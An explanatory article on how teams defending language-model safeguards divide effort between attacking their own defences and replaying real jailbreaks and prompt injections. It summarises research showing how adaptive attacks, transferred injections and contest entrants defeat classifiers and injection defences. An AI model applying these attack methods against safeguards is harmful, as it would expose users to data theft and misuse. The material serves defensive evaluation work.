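# Dividing effort between attacking your own AI safeguard and replaying real attacks

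## What are the two kinds of work, and why do they compete for effort?

Companies that offer language models to the public protect them against misuse with safeguards: training that teaches a model to decline certain requests, instructions included in every conversation, and separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. Some users try to get past these safeguards, and the team that maintains them has two ways to keep up. It can design attacks on its own safeguard, or pay someone to design them (self-attack). It can also collect attacks that outsiders have made (real attacks), run them against the current version of the safeguard (replay), and build defences against the ones that still work. Both kinds of work need the same specialists, computing budget and repair queue, so time spent on one reduces the time available for the other.

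### A chatbot with two classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a safeguard simple enough to serve as the standard case. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built it to stop a chatbot from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It consists of two classifiers, which are language models trained to tell harmful text from harmless text. The input classifier reads the user's message, and the output classifier reads the answer as the chatbot produces it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the safeguard stops the answer if that estimate crosses a threshold.

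A jailbreak is an input that gets harmful help out of the chatbot despite these safeguards. A single answer is of limited use to someone who needs guidance through a long technical process, so Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that work on the vast majority of questions in a field.

In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind report, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarise unread emails. One email, sent by an attacker, contains instructions to forward the user's private mail. The assistant has to read that email to do its job, and current models do not perfectly separate instructions they should follow from material they should only process. A classifier that checked only the user's request would miss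 the attack, because the request itself is harmless.

Two rates describe how well a safeguard works, and neither means much alone. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets what he wants. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks. A chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Anthropic's prototype went some way in that direction: it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. (Both figures count all refusals in ordinary traffic, which approximates the false refusal rate as long as nearly all of that traffic is harmless.)

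The attack success rate depends heavily on which attempts are counted. Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the prompts that testers had written against the prototype and ran them on a chatbot with ordinary safety training and no classifiers. About 14% succeeded. The team also composed a different collection of attempts from known techniques and removed those that failed even on a model without safety training. Against a newer chatbot of the same family, also without classifiers, 86% of these attempts succeeded. Both the questions and the models differed, so the comparison is loose, but much of the gap probably comes from the choice of attempts. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the testers had often changed the meaning of their questions to slip past the classifiers. Shi and colleagues instead take the best injection that each attack method produced and report the share of simulated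 conversations in which it extracted the private detail.

A static test set is a collection of attacks that stays the same whatever the defence does. It takes little effort to rerun and lets developers compare successive versions of a safeguard. An adaptive attack changes in response to the defence it faces, usually through many rounds of trying, observing and revising. The two can give very different results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 published defences, mostly with success rates above 90%, although most of those defences had originally reported rates near zero.

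### Find, confirm, repair, retest

Every attack goes through the same cycle, whatever its source. Someone finds it, someone confirms that it works and finds out why, engineers repair the safeguard, and the team tests again.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the cycle for a browser agent, a version of ChatGPT that clicks and types on web pages for its user. OpenAI trained a language model to write prompt injections against the agent, rewarding it for success. This automated attacker can test a draft on a simulation of the agent, inspect the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the draft before committing to a final version. When it finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI retrains the agent against it and looks for other fixes in monitoring and in the agent's instructions. OpenAI can also feed real attacks into this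 loop by imitating techniques it observes outside adversaries using.

It is easy to underrate the work of confirming reported attacks. During the test of Anthropic's prototype, one report looked like a universal jailbreak, but investigation traced it to an error in the deployment software, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Retraining the classifier would not have fixed that error. Many of the other high-scoring reports relied on exploiting the grading, for instance with very long answers that collected points through volume.

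After a repair, the team has at least two things to check. It can replay the old attack to see whether the repair worked, and run harmless requests to see whether the false refusal rate rose. To find out whether a modified attack would now succeed, the team needs new self-attacks or new outsiders. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) combines both kinds of work in a two-stage routine, in which testers first explore freely and then turn some of their successful attacks into reproducible test cases that the team replays on later versions.

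*Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teaming (attacking a system in order to test it), describes work that runs from hypothesising risks through designing and conducting tests to proposing mitigations. Employers often expect the same people to carry out the attacks and propose the mitigations. One interviewee described a red team that was told to invent new strategies and leave existing ones alone. An instruction like that decides how the team divides its effort without anyone having weighed the choice.

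### What an hour buys

Skilled human attack takes the most effort. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on the system that followed the two-classifier design. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. That discovery took 30 hours. The vulnerability discovery rate, the number of serious weaknesses found per thousand attack queries, was therefore about 0.005. As a safeguard improves, testers need more hours and attempts to learn anything new about it this way.

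Automated self-attack replaces much of the labour with queries and computing. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 to create a highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google's smaller model of the time. The method that used the fewest queries usually needed no more than a few thousand, while another used about 125,000 in one scenario. These figures exclude the work of the engineers who built the attack programs and the simulated inboxes. Testing many defences also becomes expensive. Shi and colleagues compared eight defences in only one scenario because running all the scenarios would have cost too much.

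Replay needs little invention. The effort goes into collecting attacks, removing duplicates, adapting them to a changed product, and above all labelling, because a person or an automated grader must judge whether each answer would have helped an attacker. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to check each answer against a list of the key information found in answers from an unrestricted model. Automated graders make mistakes, and attacks can fool them as they fool safeguards, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

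Both kinds of work require repair time. Each confirmed weakness needs training examples or a changed rule, then a new round of tests. A team that finds weaknesses faster than it can fix them gains little from finding more.

### Outsiders on the developer's terms

Some attacks fall between self-attacks, such as those a contractor writes to the developer's brief, and real attacks, such as a jailbreak that a stranger posts on a forum. They come from bounty hunters, whom a company pays for the weaknesses they report, and from contest entrants and government testers. The defending team does not design these attacks and may not have thought of the ideas behind them, but the developer usually sets the target, the rules and the access. Anthropic, for example, chose the ten questions that its bounty hunters had to get answered and told them which of their submitted answers had passed, feedback that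 ordinary attackers do not get.

Government testers have more independence, though they too depend on the developer for access to an unreleased system. The British AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI all attacked versions of the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that third parties either gather the evidence about a safeguard or assess what the developer has gathered. Attacks by all these testers show what capable outsiders can do to a system they are given to attack. The developer has to examine its own traffic to learn how often people attempt the same thing uninvited.

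### Measuring and repairing

Measurement and repair compete for attacks, much as self-attack and replay compete for hours, because an attack used to repair a safeguard is no longer a good test of it. Suppose a team has collected 200 working attacks, retrains its classifier on all of them, and finds that four still succeed. The 2% success rate is evidence that the retraining worked on those attacks, but it is very little help in predicting how the classifier will handle new ones, since a classifier that had simply memorised the 200 would have scored even better. If the team had trained on 150 and set 50 aside, the result on those 50 would give a fair estimate for further attacks from the same source, but the team would have had a quarter fewer attacks to train on.

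Held-out attacks are those a team does not use in building, training or tuning a safeguard, and they can be held out to different degrees. Sharma and colleagues assembled 5,681 attempts from techniques and text transformations that they had not used to vary the training data. Cunningham and colleagues separated training and test data by person. Their roughly 7,000 test exchanges came only from testers whose exchanges had never been used in training, which is a sensible precaution if one person's attempts resemble each other.

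Shi and colleagues show how a test set that is only partly separate from the training data can mislead. They trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, then tested it on 1,799 prompts involving five tools absent from the training data. But the attacks in those prompts had also been optimised against Gemini 2.0. Their success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. When the team let its attack programs adapt to Gemini 2.5, one still succeeded in 94.6% of test conversations in a calendar scenario. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness without this second test.

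A held-out attack can stop being a fair test once a team uses it to tune a safeguard, even if the safeguard is never trained on it. In one experiment, Cunningham and colleagues combined the scores of two detectors and chose the weights that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test set itself. This probably inflated the result very little, because they had only one number to choose and equal weights did nearly as well. The problem is worse for a team that picks among dozens of candidate repairs by their scores on one collection of attacks, because it gradually fits the safeguard to that collection. It will need fresh attacks to find out how much of the improvement is real.

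### Which attacker to prepare for

Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The principle goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher must not depend on the secrecy of the system, since the enemy may capture it. Only the key should need to stay secret, because it is much easier to replace after a leak than a whole design. Most safeguards for language models have no equivalent of a key, which makes relying on a secret design more tempting and more fragile.

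Nasr and colleagues measured how much secrecy helped MELON, a defence against prompt injection that relies on a check the attacker supposedly does not know about. The researchers' automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. Secrecy helped a little, but a developer who relied on it would still have been badly exposed.

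There is also a practical argument for telling testers everything. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that a bad actor might put in far more effort than a red team can, and suggests making up for this by giving the red team full knowledge of the safeguards or by loosening the thresholds. Developers can brief testers without publishing the design. Anthropic described its architecture to the bounty hunters but left some details out of the paper for security reasons.

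A developer may still care most about the attacks it receives, because those are the ones doing harm now. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer worried about novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The test is whether getting past the safeguard would take more time than a novice is willing to spend. By that standard, a weakness that takes a specialist 100 hours to find looks tolerable until the specialist posts it and a novice can copy it in a minute. The developer therefore watches social media and black markets, and buys jailbreaks when the price drops to what a novice might pay. Nasr and colleagues concede that filters their adaptive attacks defeated can still stop some unsophisticated attacks. Such filters are useful for a product whose attackers are mostly unsophisticated.

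### The question for a limited budget

The value of the next hour of either kind of work depends on the chance that it finds a weakness the team has not already closed, the harm attackers would have done through that weakness before the team closed it anyway, and how much of that harm the repair prevents. Any new false refusals reduce that value. Replaying real attacks gives the team at least some evidence about the harm, because somebody has made those attacks, but it becomes less likely to reveal anything new as the safeguard comes to cover the collection. Attacking its own safeguard can help the team find a weakness before anyone exploits it, but the team then has to guess whether anyone would have.

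Both kinds of work also produce an attack success rate, but the two rates mean different things. A low rate on replayed attacks shows that the safeguard stops most attacks of the kinds the team already has. A low rate after a determined self-attack applies to a wider range of attacks, but it still depends on the skill and budget of the people who tried. Nasr and colleagues note that testing can fail to break a defence but cannot prove it robust.

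## How much does a score depend on whether the attacks were designed against the defence?

Researchers working on image classifiers faced this question almost a decade before companies began selling chatbots. They found that a classifier could mislabel an image after changes too small for a person to notice. Many teams published defences against these altered images, called adversarial examples, and other teams kept breaking those defences.

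Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker who knows both the classifier and the defence. The standard attack computes a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make the correct label less likely. It then alters the image slightly in that direction and repeats. Seven of the nine defences did well because they disrupted this computation. Some contained a step with no usable gradient, some altered the image at random so that the gradient kept changing, and some passed the image through so many computations that the gradient became too small or too large to be useful. Images that fooled the classifier still existed, but the standard attack failed to find them. Athalye and colleagues adapted the attack to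 each obstacle, stayed within the limits on image changes that each paper had set, and defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. With any of those six defences used alone, the classifier labelled at most 9% of the attacked images correctly.

An attacker who knows more about a defence should never do worse than one who knows less, since he can ignore the extra knowledge. Athalye and colleagues used this to check whether a defence had been tested properly. If attacks that don't use the gradient beat attacks that do, the gradient-based attack has got stuck, and its failure is not evidence that the defence works.

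The same pattern continued after their paper. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) recount that later tests found flaws in most new defences, at least among those without a mathematical proof. Citing a 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues, they add that these tests often used standard attacks that were already available when the defence came out. In those cases, the inventors could have found the weakness themselves. Schwinn and colleagues also describe simple checks that Carlini and others had proposed in 2019. One is to give the attack more computing and see whether it does better. Another is to remove the limit on how far the image may change. Any defence must then fail, because the attacker can swap the image for a different one, so a defence that seems to survive has only stopped the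 attack from working properly.

The second check does not carry over well to language models. An attacker who may type anything is already unconstrained, and Schwinn and colleagues observed in early 2025 that even such attackers needed considerable manual effort. So when an attack program fails against a chatbot, it is hard to tell whether the safeguard is strong or the program is weak. The programs also needed a lot of computation. Nasr and colleagues cite a well-known gradient-based attack on text that makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps to optimise a string of 20 tokens. Without a reliable attack that took little computation, developers of defences mostly used static test sets, or general-purpose attack programs with small computing budgets and no adjustment to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice for image classifiers ten years earlier.

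### Twelve defences, tested again

Their own study, from October 2025, applied the older discipline to 12 published defences. Three change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material, and RPO adds a protective passage that its developers optimised against a collection of attacks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are detectors, separate classifiers that screen text for the model. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a hidden check.

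The attacks came from four families, all of which repeat a cycle of proposing an attack, scoring the result, keeping the promising attempts and revising them. Gradient-based methods use the model's internal computations to choose tokens. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. Search methods keep a pool of drafts and have a language model rewrite the better ones. The fourth family was human contestants. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning on four defences, adding a gradient-based attack for one of them, RPO, and used both search and human contestants on the other eight. The search could make up to 800 queries for each attacked task.

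MetaSecAlign's developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an agent reads material that an attacker may have planted. The adaptive search succeeded on 96% of the attacked tasks. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had static rates as low as 1% on the same benchmark and adaptive rates above 95%. In jailbreak tests, which counted success per harmful request from a standard collection, reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. It also succeeded in every case tried against StruQ. The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on a text-classification task that the attacker substituted for the user's. It was over 80%, about the same as with no defence.

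The 1% figure comes from a run in which Spotlighting protected the MetaSecAlign model. That model on its own let through only 5% of the static attacks when Nasr and colleagues reran them, so there was little left for Spotlighting to block. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which doesn't have MetaSecAlign's training, Spotlighting lowered the static rate from 30% to 28%. The table covers Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model. Attack success rates are shares of attacked tasks, which were drawn from a set of 80. The static attack is a single template that comes with AgentDojo.

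| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
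| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so the static test could not distinguish a good defence from a useless one. A developer who added any of the seven defences to this model and ran that test could have reported a perfect score. The adaptive search succeeded against the undefended model on three quarters of the tasks. Its results also suggest that some of the defences helped somewhat, although with 80 tasks and one run of the search on each, differences of ten points may be chance.

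On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static test does separate the defences, but not very usefully. PIGuard and MELON both stopped every static attack, but the search then succeeded on 71% of tasks against PIGuard and 89% against MELON. PIGuard was the most resistant of the detectors but also one of the most disruptive. The agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, compared with 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would stay as resistant if someone tuned it to an acceptable false refusal rate.

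### Broken at what price?

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, and they say they were not studying how hard that was. They gave the attacker ample computing power and do not count a defence as truly secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. That standard is usual in security research but severe for a team worried mainly about novices.

Other choices also favoured the attacker. For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work. When they attacked detectors, they passed the detector's confidence score back to the search program so that it could tell which failed attempts had come close. Someone attacking a product from outside would often learn only whether the attempt worked. The researchers also followed each defence's original test where they could, so the attacker's goal differs between defences, and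 they warn against comparing the rates for this reason. The rates of 100% for Circuit Breakers and 95% for Prompt Sandwiching, for example, don't show that Circuit Breakers is weaker.

The query counts give a rough idea of the effort an attack takes. Among the tasks where the search succeeded, the median number of queries on Gemini 2.5 Pro was 13 without a defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. On GPT-5 Mini it was 58 without a defence and 110 with MELON. These numbers are small, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. But the medians exclude tasks where the search failed, and they don't account for the skilled labour of building the search program.

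The study may understate what attackers can do, for two reasons. Nasr and colleagues ran the search only once per task, and because they saw large differences between runs, they expect that repeating it would raise the success rates against GPT-5 Mini as well. Human contestants also collectively beat every scenario on which the researchers compared them with the search.

The study is evidence against 12 defences that mostly ask a model to recognise or resist an attack, but it does not establish that every possible defence fails. The researchers left out designs in which an agent settles its plan before it reads any outside material. An injection cannot change a plan that already exists, so these designs would have blocked the attack in most of the chosen tasks. However, they suit only some tasks and make the agent less useful.

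### The same attack programs, before and after adding a defence

The comparison between AgentDojo's template and the search is confounded, because the search is both fitted to the defence and a much better attack in general. It raised the success rate on bare Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to 100%, even though there was no defence to adapt to. Much of the difference between static and adaptive scores might therefore come from the quality of the attack. Measuring how much comes from the fitting requires holding the attack program constant.

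Shi and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.0 in work published in May 2025. They tested eight defences against three attack programs. In the first round, the programs optimised their injections on the undefended model, and the team then tried those injections on the model with each defence added. In the second round, the programs optimised their injections directly against the defended model. In both rounds, the attacker's goal was to extract a user's passport number through a shared calendar event. Success rates are again the share of simulated conversations in which the attack worked, using the best injection from each program. Two of the programs, Actor Critic and TAP, write injections in ordinary language, while the third, Beam Search, adds meaningless tokens.

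The adaptive attack succeeded more often in 15 of the 24 pairs of attack and defence, equally often in one, and less often in eight. Some of the large increases were against Spotlighting, where Actor Critic's success rate rose from 18% to 82% and Beam Search's from 13% to 65%. The table shows the highest rate that any of the three programs reached against each defence.

| Defence | How it works | Best attack from the undefended model | Best attack made against the defence |
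|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | Describes injections to the model and shows it some | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text and tells the model not to trust it | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword outside text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells the model, after the outside text, not to reveal private data | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks text that is improbable as language | 99.8% | 75.0% |
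| Self-reflection | Asks the model whether an attack has succeeded | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Checks whether the answer follows orders in the outside text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | Checks whether the answer fits the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

A developer who had stopped after the first round would have thought that examples in the prompt blocked about a third of the strongest attacks, when in fact they blocked almost nothing. The increases in this table are smaller than the jumps from nearly zero to over 90% in the other study, which fits the suspicion that much of those jumps came from the quality of the attack. An injection optimised on the undefended model is already much stronger than a stock template.

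Two of the defences kept attack success rates low in both rounds. They may be as strong as this suggests, but Shi and colleagues suspect that the Warning and the classifiers suit this simple scenario, in which the attacker wants one extra action, and might do worse in a more complicated one. The Warning would also hinder a user who wants the assistant to send private data to someone.

### Why did the adaptive attack sometimes do worse?

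In each of the eight reversals, an old injection had a higher success rate against the defended model than the new one, which means that the program searching for the best injection did not find it. The best injection is by definition the one with the highest success rate against that model, so no injection developed elsewhere can do better.

Two of the eight reversals are negligible differences of 0.2 percentage points, or one conversation in a test set of 500. The other six are too large to dismiss. Against the retrieved-data classifier, Actor Critic's success rate fell from 68% to 5% when the program worked on the defended model, and TAP's fell from 38% to 11%.

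Shi and colleagues suspect a cause similar to the obfuscated gradients of the image classifiers. An attack program improves its drafts by comparing how well they do, so it gets little useful feedback from a classifier that rejects nearly all of them. Paraphrasing can cause a similar problem if the rewording makes a good draft score badly on one try and better on the next. Actor Critic and Beam Search both did worse when they optimised directly against paraphrasing. A program that optimises on the undefended model gets clear feedback, and some of the attacks it finds also get past the defence.

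This explanation is plausible but unproven, and it does not fit every case. The perplexity filter blocks text that reads like gibberish. TAP writes ordinary sentences, and its old injections succeeded in 99.8% of conversations with the filter in place. When TAP ran against the filtered model, its success rate fell to 62.4%, although the filter should hardly have affected it. That run probably just went badly, but with only one reported result for each pair, we can't distinguish bad luck from poor feedback.

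A team that ran only adaptive attacks would have measured an attack success rate of about 15% against the retrieved-data classifier, making it one of the best of the eight defences. But injections the team had already developed against the undefended model succeeded in 68% of conversations. These results support the 2019 recommendation by Carlini and others, noted by Shi and colleagues, to test with such transferred attacks. Transferred attacks test the strength of the adaptive attack as much as that of the defence. The higher of the two rates is the better estimate of how often attacks succeed against a defence, though even that may be too low.

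### Adapting, or just trying more often?

An adaptive attacker gets more attempts than a static test allows, and the extra attempts might raise the success rate even if the attacker learned nothing from them. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, separates the effect of having more attempts from the effect of learning from them.

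Their benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a language model does a job such as reviewing expenses or sorting support tickets, and an attacking model controls part of what it reads. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds. After each round it sees the defender's answer and the result, while the defender starts afresh with no memory of earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests altogether. If one counts only the first round, the attack success rate, here the share of contests the attacker wins, was 0% against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. After 15 rounds it was 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and still rising. (The abstract that Jain and colleagues give on the conference's site has slightly different figures, 8.3% to 19.0%.)

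To isolate the effect of learning, the researchers ran a smaller experiment on three scenarios. Two versions of the attacker each had 15 attempts, but only one could see its earlier attempts and the defender's answers. That version won 13 of 36 contests, and the other won none. The sample is small, and zero wins in 36 is compatible with a true win rate of up to about 10%, but the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. On these scenarios, repeated attempts without feedback achieved little or nothing.

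In another experiment, an Opus attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defender could remember the earlier rounds. A product that treats each conversation as new lacks this protection when an attacker starts a new conversation.

These success rates are far below those in the 2025 study. Newer models may be part of the reason, but the query budget surely is too. Half of the successful searches against undefended GPT-5 Mini had needed 58 queries or more, and a limit of 15 would have cut them off. The benchmark also uses commercial models as attackers, which may decline to write some attacks, whereas Nasr and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with a model that had no safety training. The scoring adds some uncertainty because it relies on automatic checks for forbidden content in the defender's output, and a broader version of those checks raises the total from 108 successes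 to 152. An adaptive attack success rate means little without the number of attempts, the feedback and the attacking model.

The same pattern holds for jailbreaks against several safeguards at once. In *STACK*, a study by FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline of layered safeguards and tested it on a set of clearly harmful requests. A standard attack succeeded on 0% of the requests, while an attack they designed for the pipeline succeeded on 71%.

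### Why old attacks give flattering scores

Attacks get into a collection because they worked on some system, usually an earlier model or a current model without the defence that a team now wants to test. They fit the weaknesses of that system, and there is no particular reason to expect the new one to share them.

Jain and colleagues measured how specific this fit can be. They saved the inputs from 62 contests that the attacker had won and replayed each sequence three times against each of the three models. Against the model that the attack had originally beaten, 67% of the replays worked. The rest failed although the attack had not changed, so a single failed replay does not prove that a vulnerability has been fixed. Against the other two models, only 12% worked. Transfer also depended on direction. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those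 that had beaten Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Someone who tested GPT-5.4 with attacks collected from Gemini would have seen a reassuring 5% success rate, mostly because the attacks had been developed against a different model.

Defences are often built using attacks similar to those in the tests. The Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard detectors are small language models trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. RPO's protective passage was optimised against earlier attacks, and the three retrained models learned from attacks that their developers had generated in advance. A public collection of similar attacks is therefore only a partly independent test of any of these defences. Nasr and colleagues add that the collections are small, which makes it easy to fit a defence to them, and that new attacks will always differ from those collected. In their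 experience, defences with reported attack success rates near zero on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break.

A static score can also understate the risk because it is an average over a fixed list of attacks, while an attacker needs only one that works. If a defence stops 99 attacks out of 100, its static attack success rate is 1%, but an attacker who can try all 100 will find the one that works and can then reuse it. The attacker can also go beyond the list by changing an attack that nearly worked.

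The average also depends on what the test set contains. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defenders' instructions, telling them to distrust late additions that contradict the main material. Against an adaptive Opus attacker on six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 26%. In two scenarios that relied on forged authority, it fell to zero. In a scenario where the defender had to keep an earlier user's password secret, the attacker won 18 of 45 contests both before and after the change. The added paragraph would therefore have looked like a complete solution on a test set consisting mainly of forged authority, and worthless on one about passwords. The difference between models also varies by scenario. Attackers had similar success rates against Opus and GPT-5.4 over all 21 scenarios, but in a repeat of the password scenario they won 30 of 60 contests against Opus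 and 6 of 60 against GPT-5.4.

A high success rate for old attacks still matters, because anyone can copy them. A low rate is evidence that the defence works only if the same attacks often succeed against the system without it. That comparison takes little effort, and for GPT-5 Mini it would have shown that the static test was uninformative before anyone designed a new attack.

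## What do a team's own attacks miss?

An attack designed against the current safeguard avoids the main fault of an old collection of attacks, but it still depends on its designer's ideas. Letting other people attack the same system is one way to find what the designer missed.

Nasr and colleagues compared an automated search with human attackers on 29 scenarios from their study of published defences. Each scenario combined an AgentDojo task with a model and a defence. The search, limited to 800 queries per scenario, succeeded in 20 of the 29 (69%). Entrants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes collectively succeeded in all 29. A team that relied on the search alone would therefore have missed successful attacks in nine scenarios.

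### Hundreds of people against one program

The 100% is a pooled result, because a scenario counted as broken if any entrant broke it. More than 500 people took part, though usually fewer tried any one scenario. Pooling can produce a high success rate even when each attacker is weak. If 300 people each had an independent 2% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.98^300, or 99.8%. The search, by contrast, ran only once on each scenario.

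Entrants in the contest beat every challenge, yet the share of submissions that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with the MELON defence rounds to 0.0%. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 24% of submissions succeeded with the PromptGuard detector and 9% without it. A detector is unlikely to make a model easier to attack, so these rates probably reflect who was submitting and how often. The contest also rewarded the shortest successful attack, which gave people a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of an attack that already worked.

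Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, which beat the other two. The search therefore seems about as good as a strong individual, but three people are not much evidence, and Nasr and colleagues add that people spent more effort on some scenarios than on others. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) cites a similar result, that the most capable language-model attackers do about as well as experienced human testers. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, and a newer model might do better.

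The pooled figure reasonably describes what a public product faces, since many people attack it and others can reuse any successful attack that gets posted. But it is poor evidence that people are better attackers than programs. Outside experts have also had some success against Anthropic's classifiers. Most of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) came from experienced testers who attacked deployed safeguards.

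### Assumptions that testers share with designers

People who test a safeguard they built tend to try the attacks they have already imagined, which are the ones they built it to stop. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue about computer security, distinguishes guarding against adversaries from "defending against mistakes in your own assumptions". A programmer worried about someone stealing a password file might move it to a part of the system that is harder to read, while a more careful programmer would rather not have to assume that nobody can read the file.

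The deployment error in Anthropic's prototype broke one such assumption, that an answer stops when the output classifier flags it. A team could have tested the classifier alone for months without noticing the error.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) observe in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that widely used collections of harmful requests consist mostly of short, straightforward, single-turn English requests with a repetitive structure. They think this lack of variety can create blind spots and helps explain why fairly naive jailbreaks succeed when they depart from the pattern. A team that starts its own attacks from such a collection inherits the same gaps.

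Adding people does not remove every blind spot. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* notes that human testers often miss highly effective inputs that look unnatural, while programs with access to a model's internals do find them. Among the attacks tried by their language-model-driven search, Nasr and colleagues saw a wide range of strategies, but at a glance none that was completely new to the research literature or the internet.

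### How the instructions narrow the search

Testers look for the failures their instructions point them to. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from "make the AI behave badly" to prompts of more than 500 words, and some didn't define what counted as harmful.

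To measure the effect of such differences, they took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers. They had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to a person's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. A broad version might name physical harm, a narrower one loss of life, and the most specific one step-by-step instructions for making a particular poison. The same attacking model then wrote 100 attacks from each set, improved them with the same refinement program, and ran them against five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. The researchers discarded failed responses and analysed the remaining 20,812. The attack success rate here is the share of attacks whose answer an automated judge scored at least 6 out of 10 for harmful compliance.

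| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad / narrower / most specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With / without examples | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With / without a definition of harm | 15.1% / 18.7% |

These differences are modest, and some are hard to interpret. Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied the harm and its level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the five original texts. Comparing instructions with and without examples therefore means comparing a few texts that also differ in other ways. The attackers were simulated, so the size of the effect on people is unknown. The researchers did find the same main patterns when they repeated the experiment with a stronger attacking model.

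A higher success rate does not necessarily mean a better search. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five target models, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with broad instructions and about 5% with either of the narrower versions. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm triggers refusals. But broad instructions also let the attacker settle for a milder harm, and the success rate counts mild and severe harms together. A team worried about poisons would learn little from many successes at milder harms.

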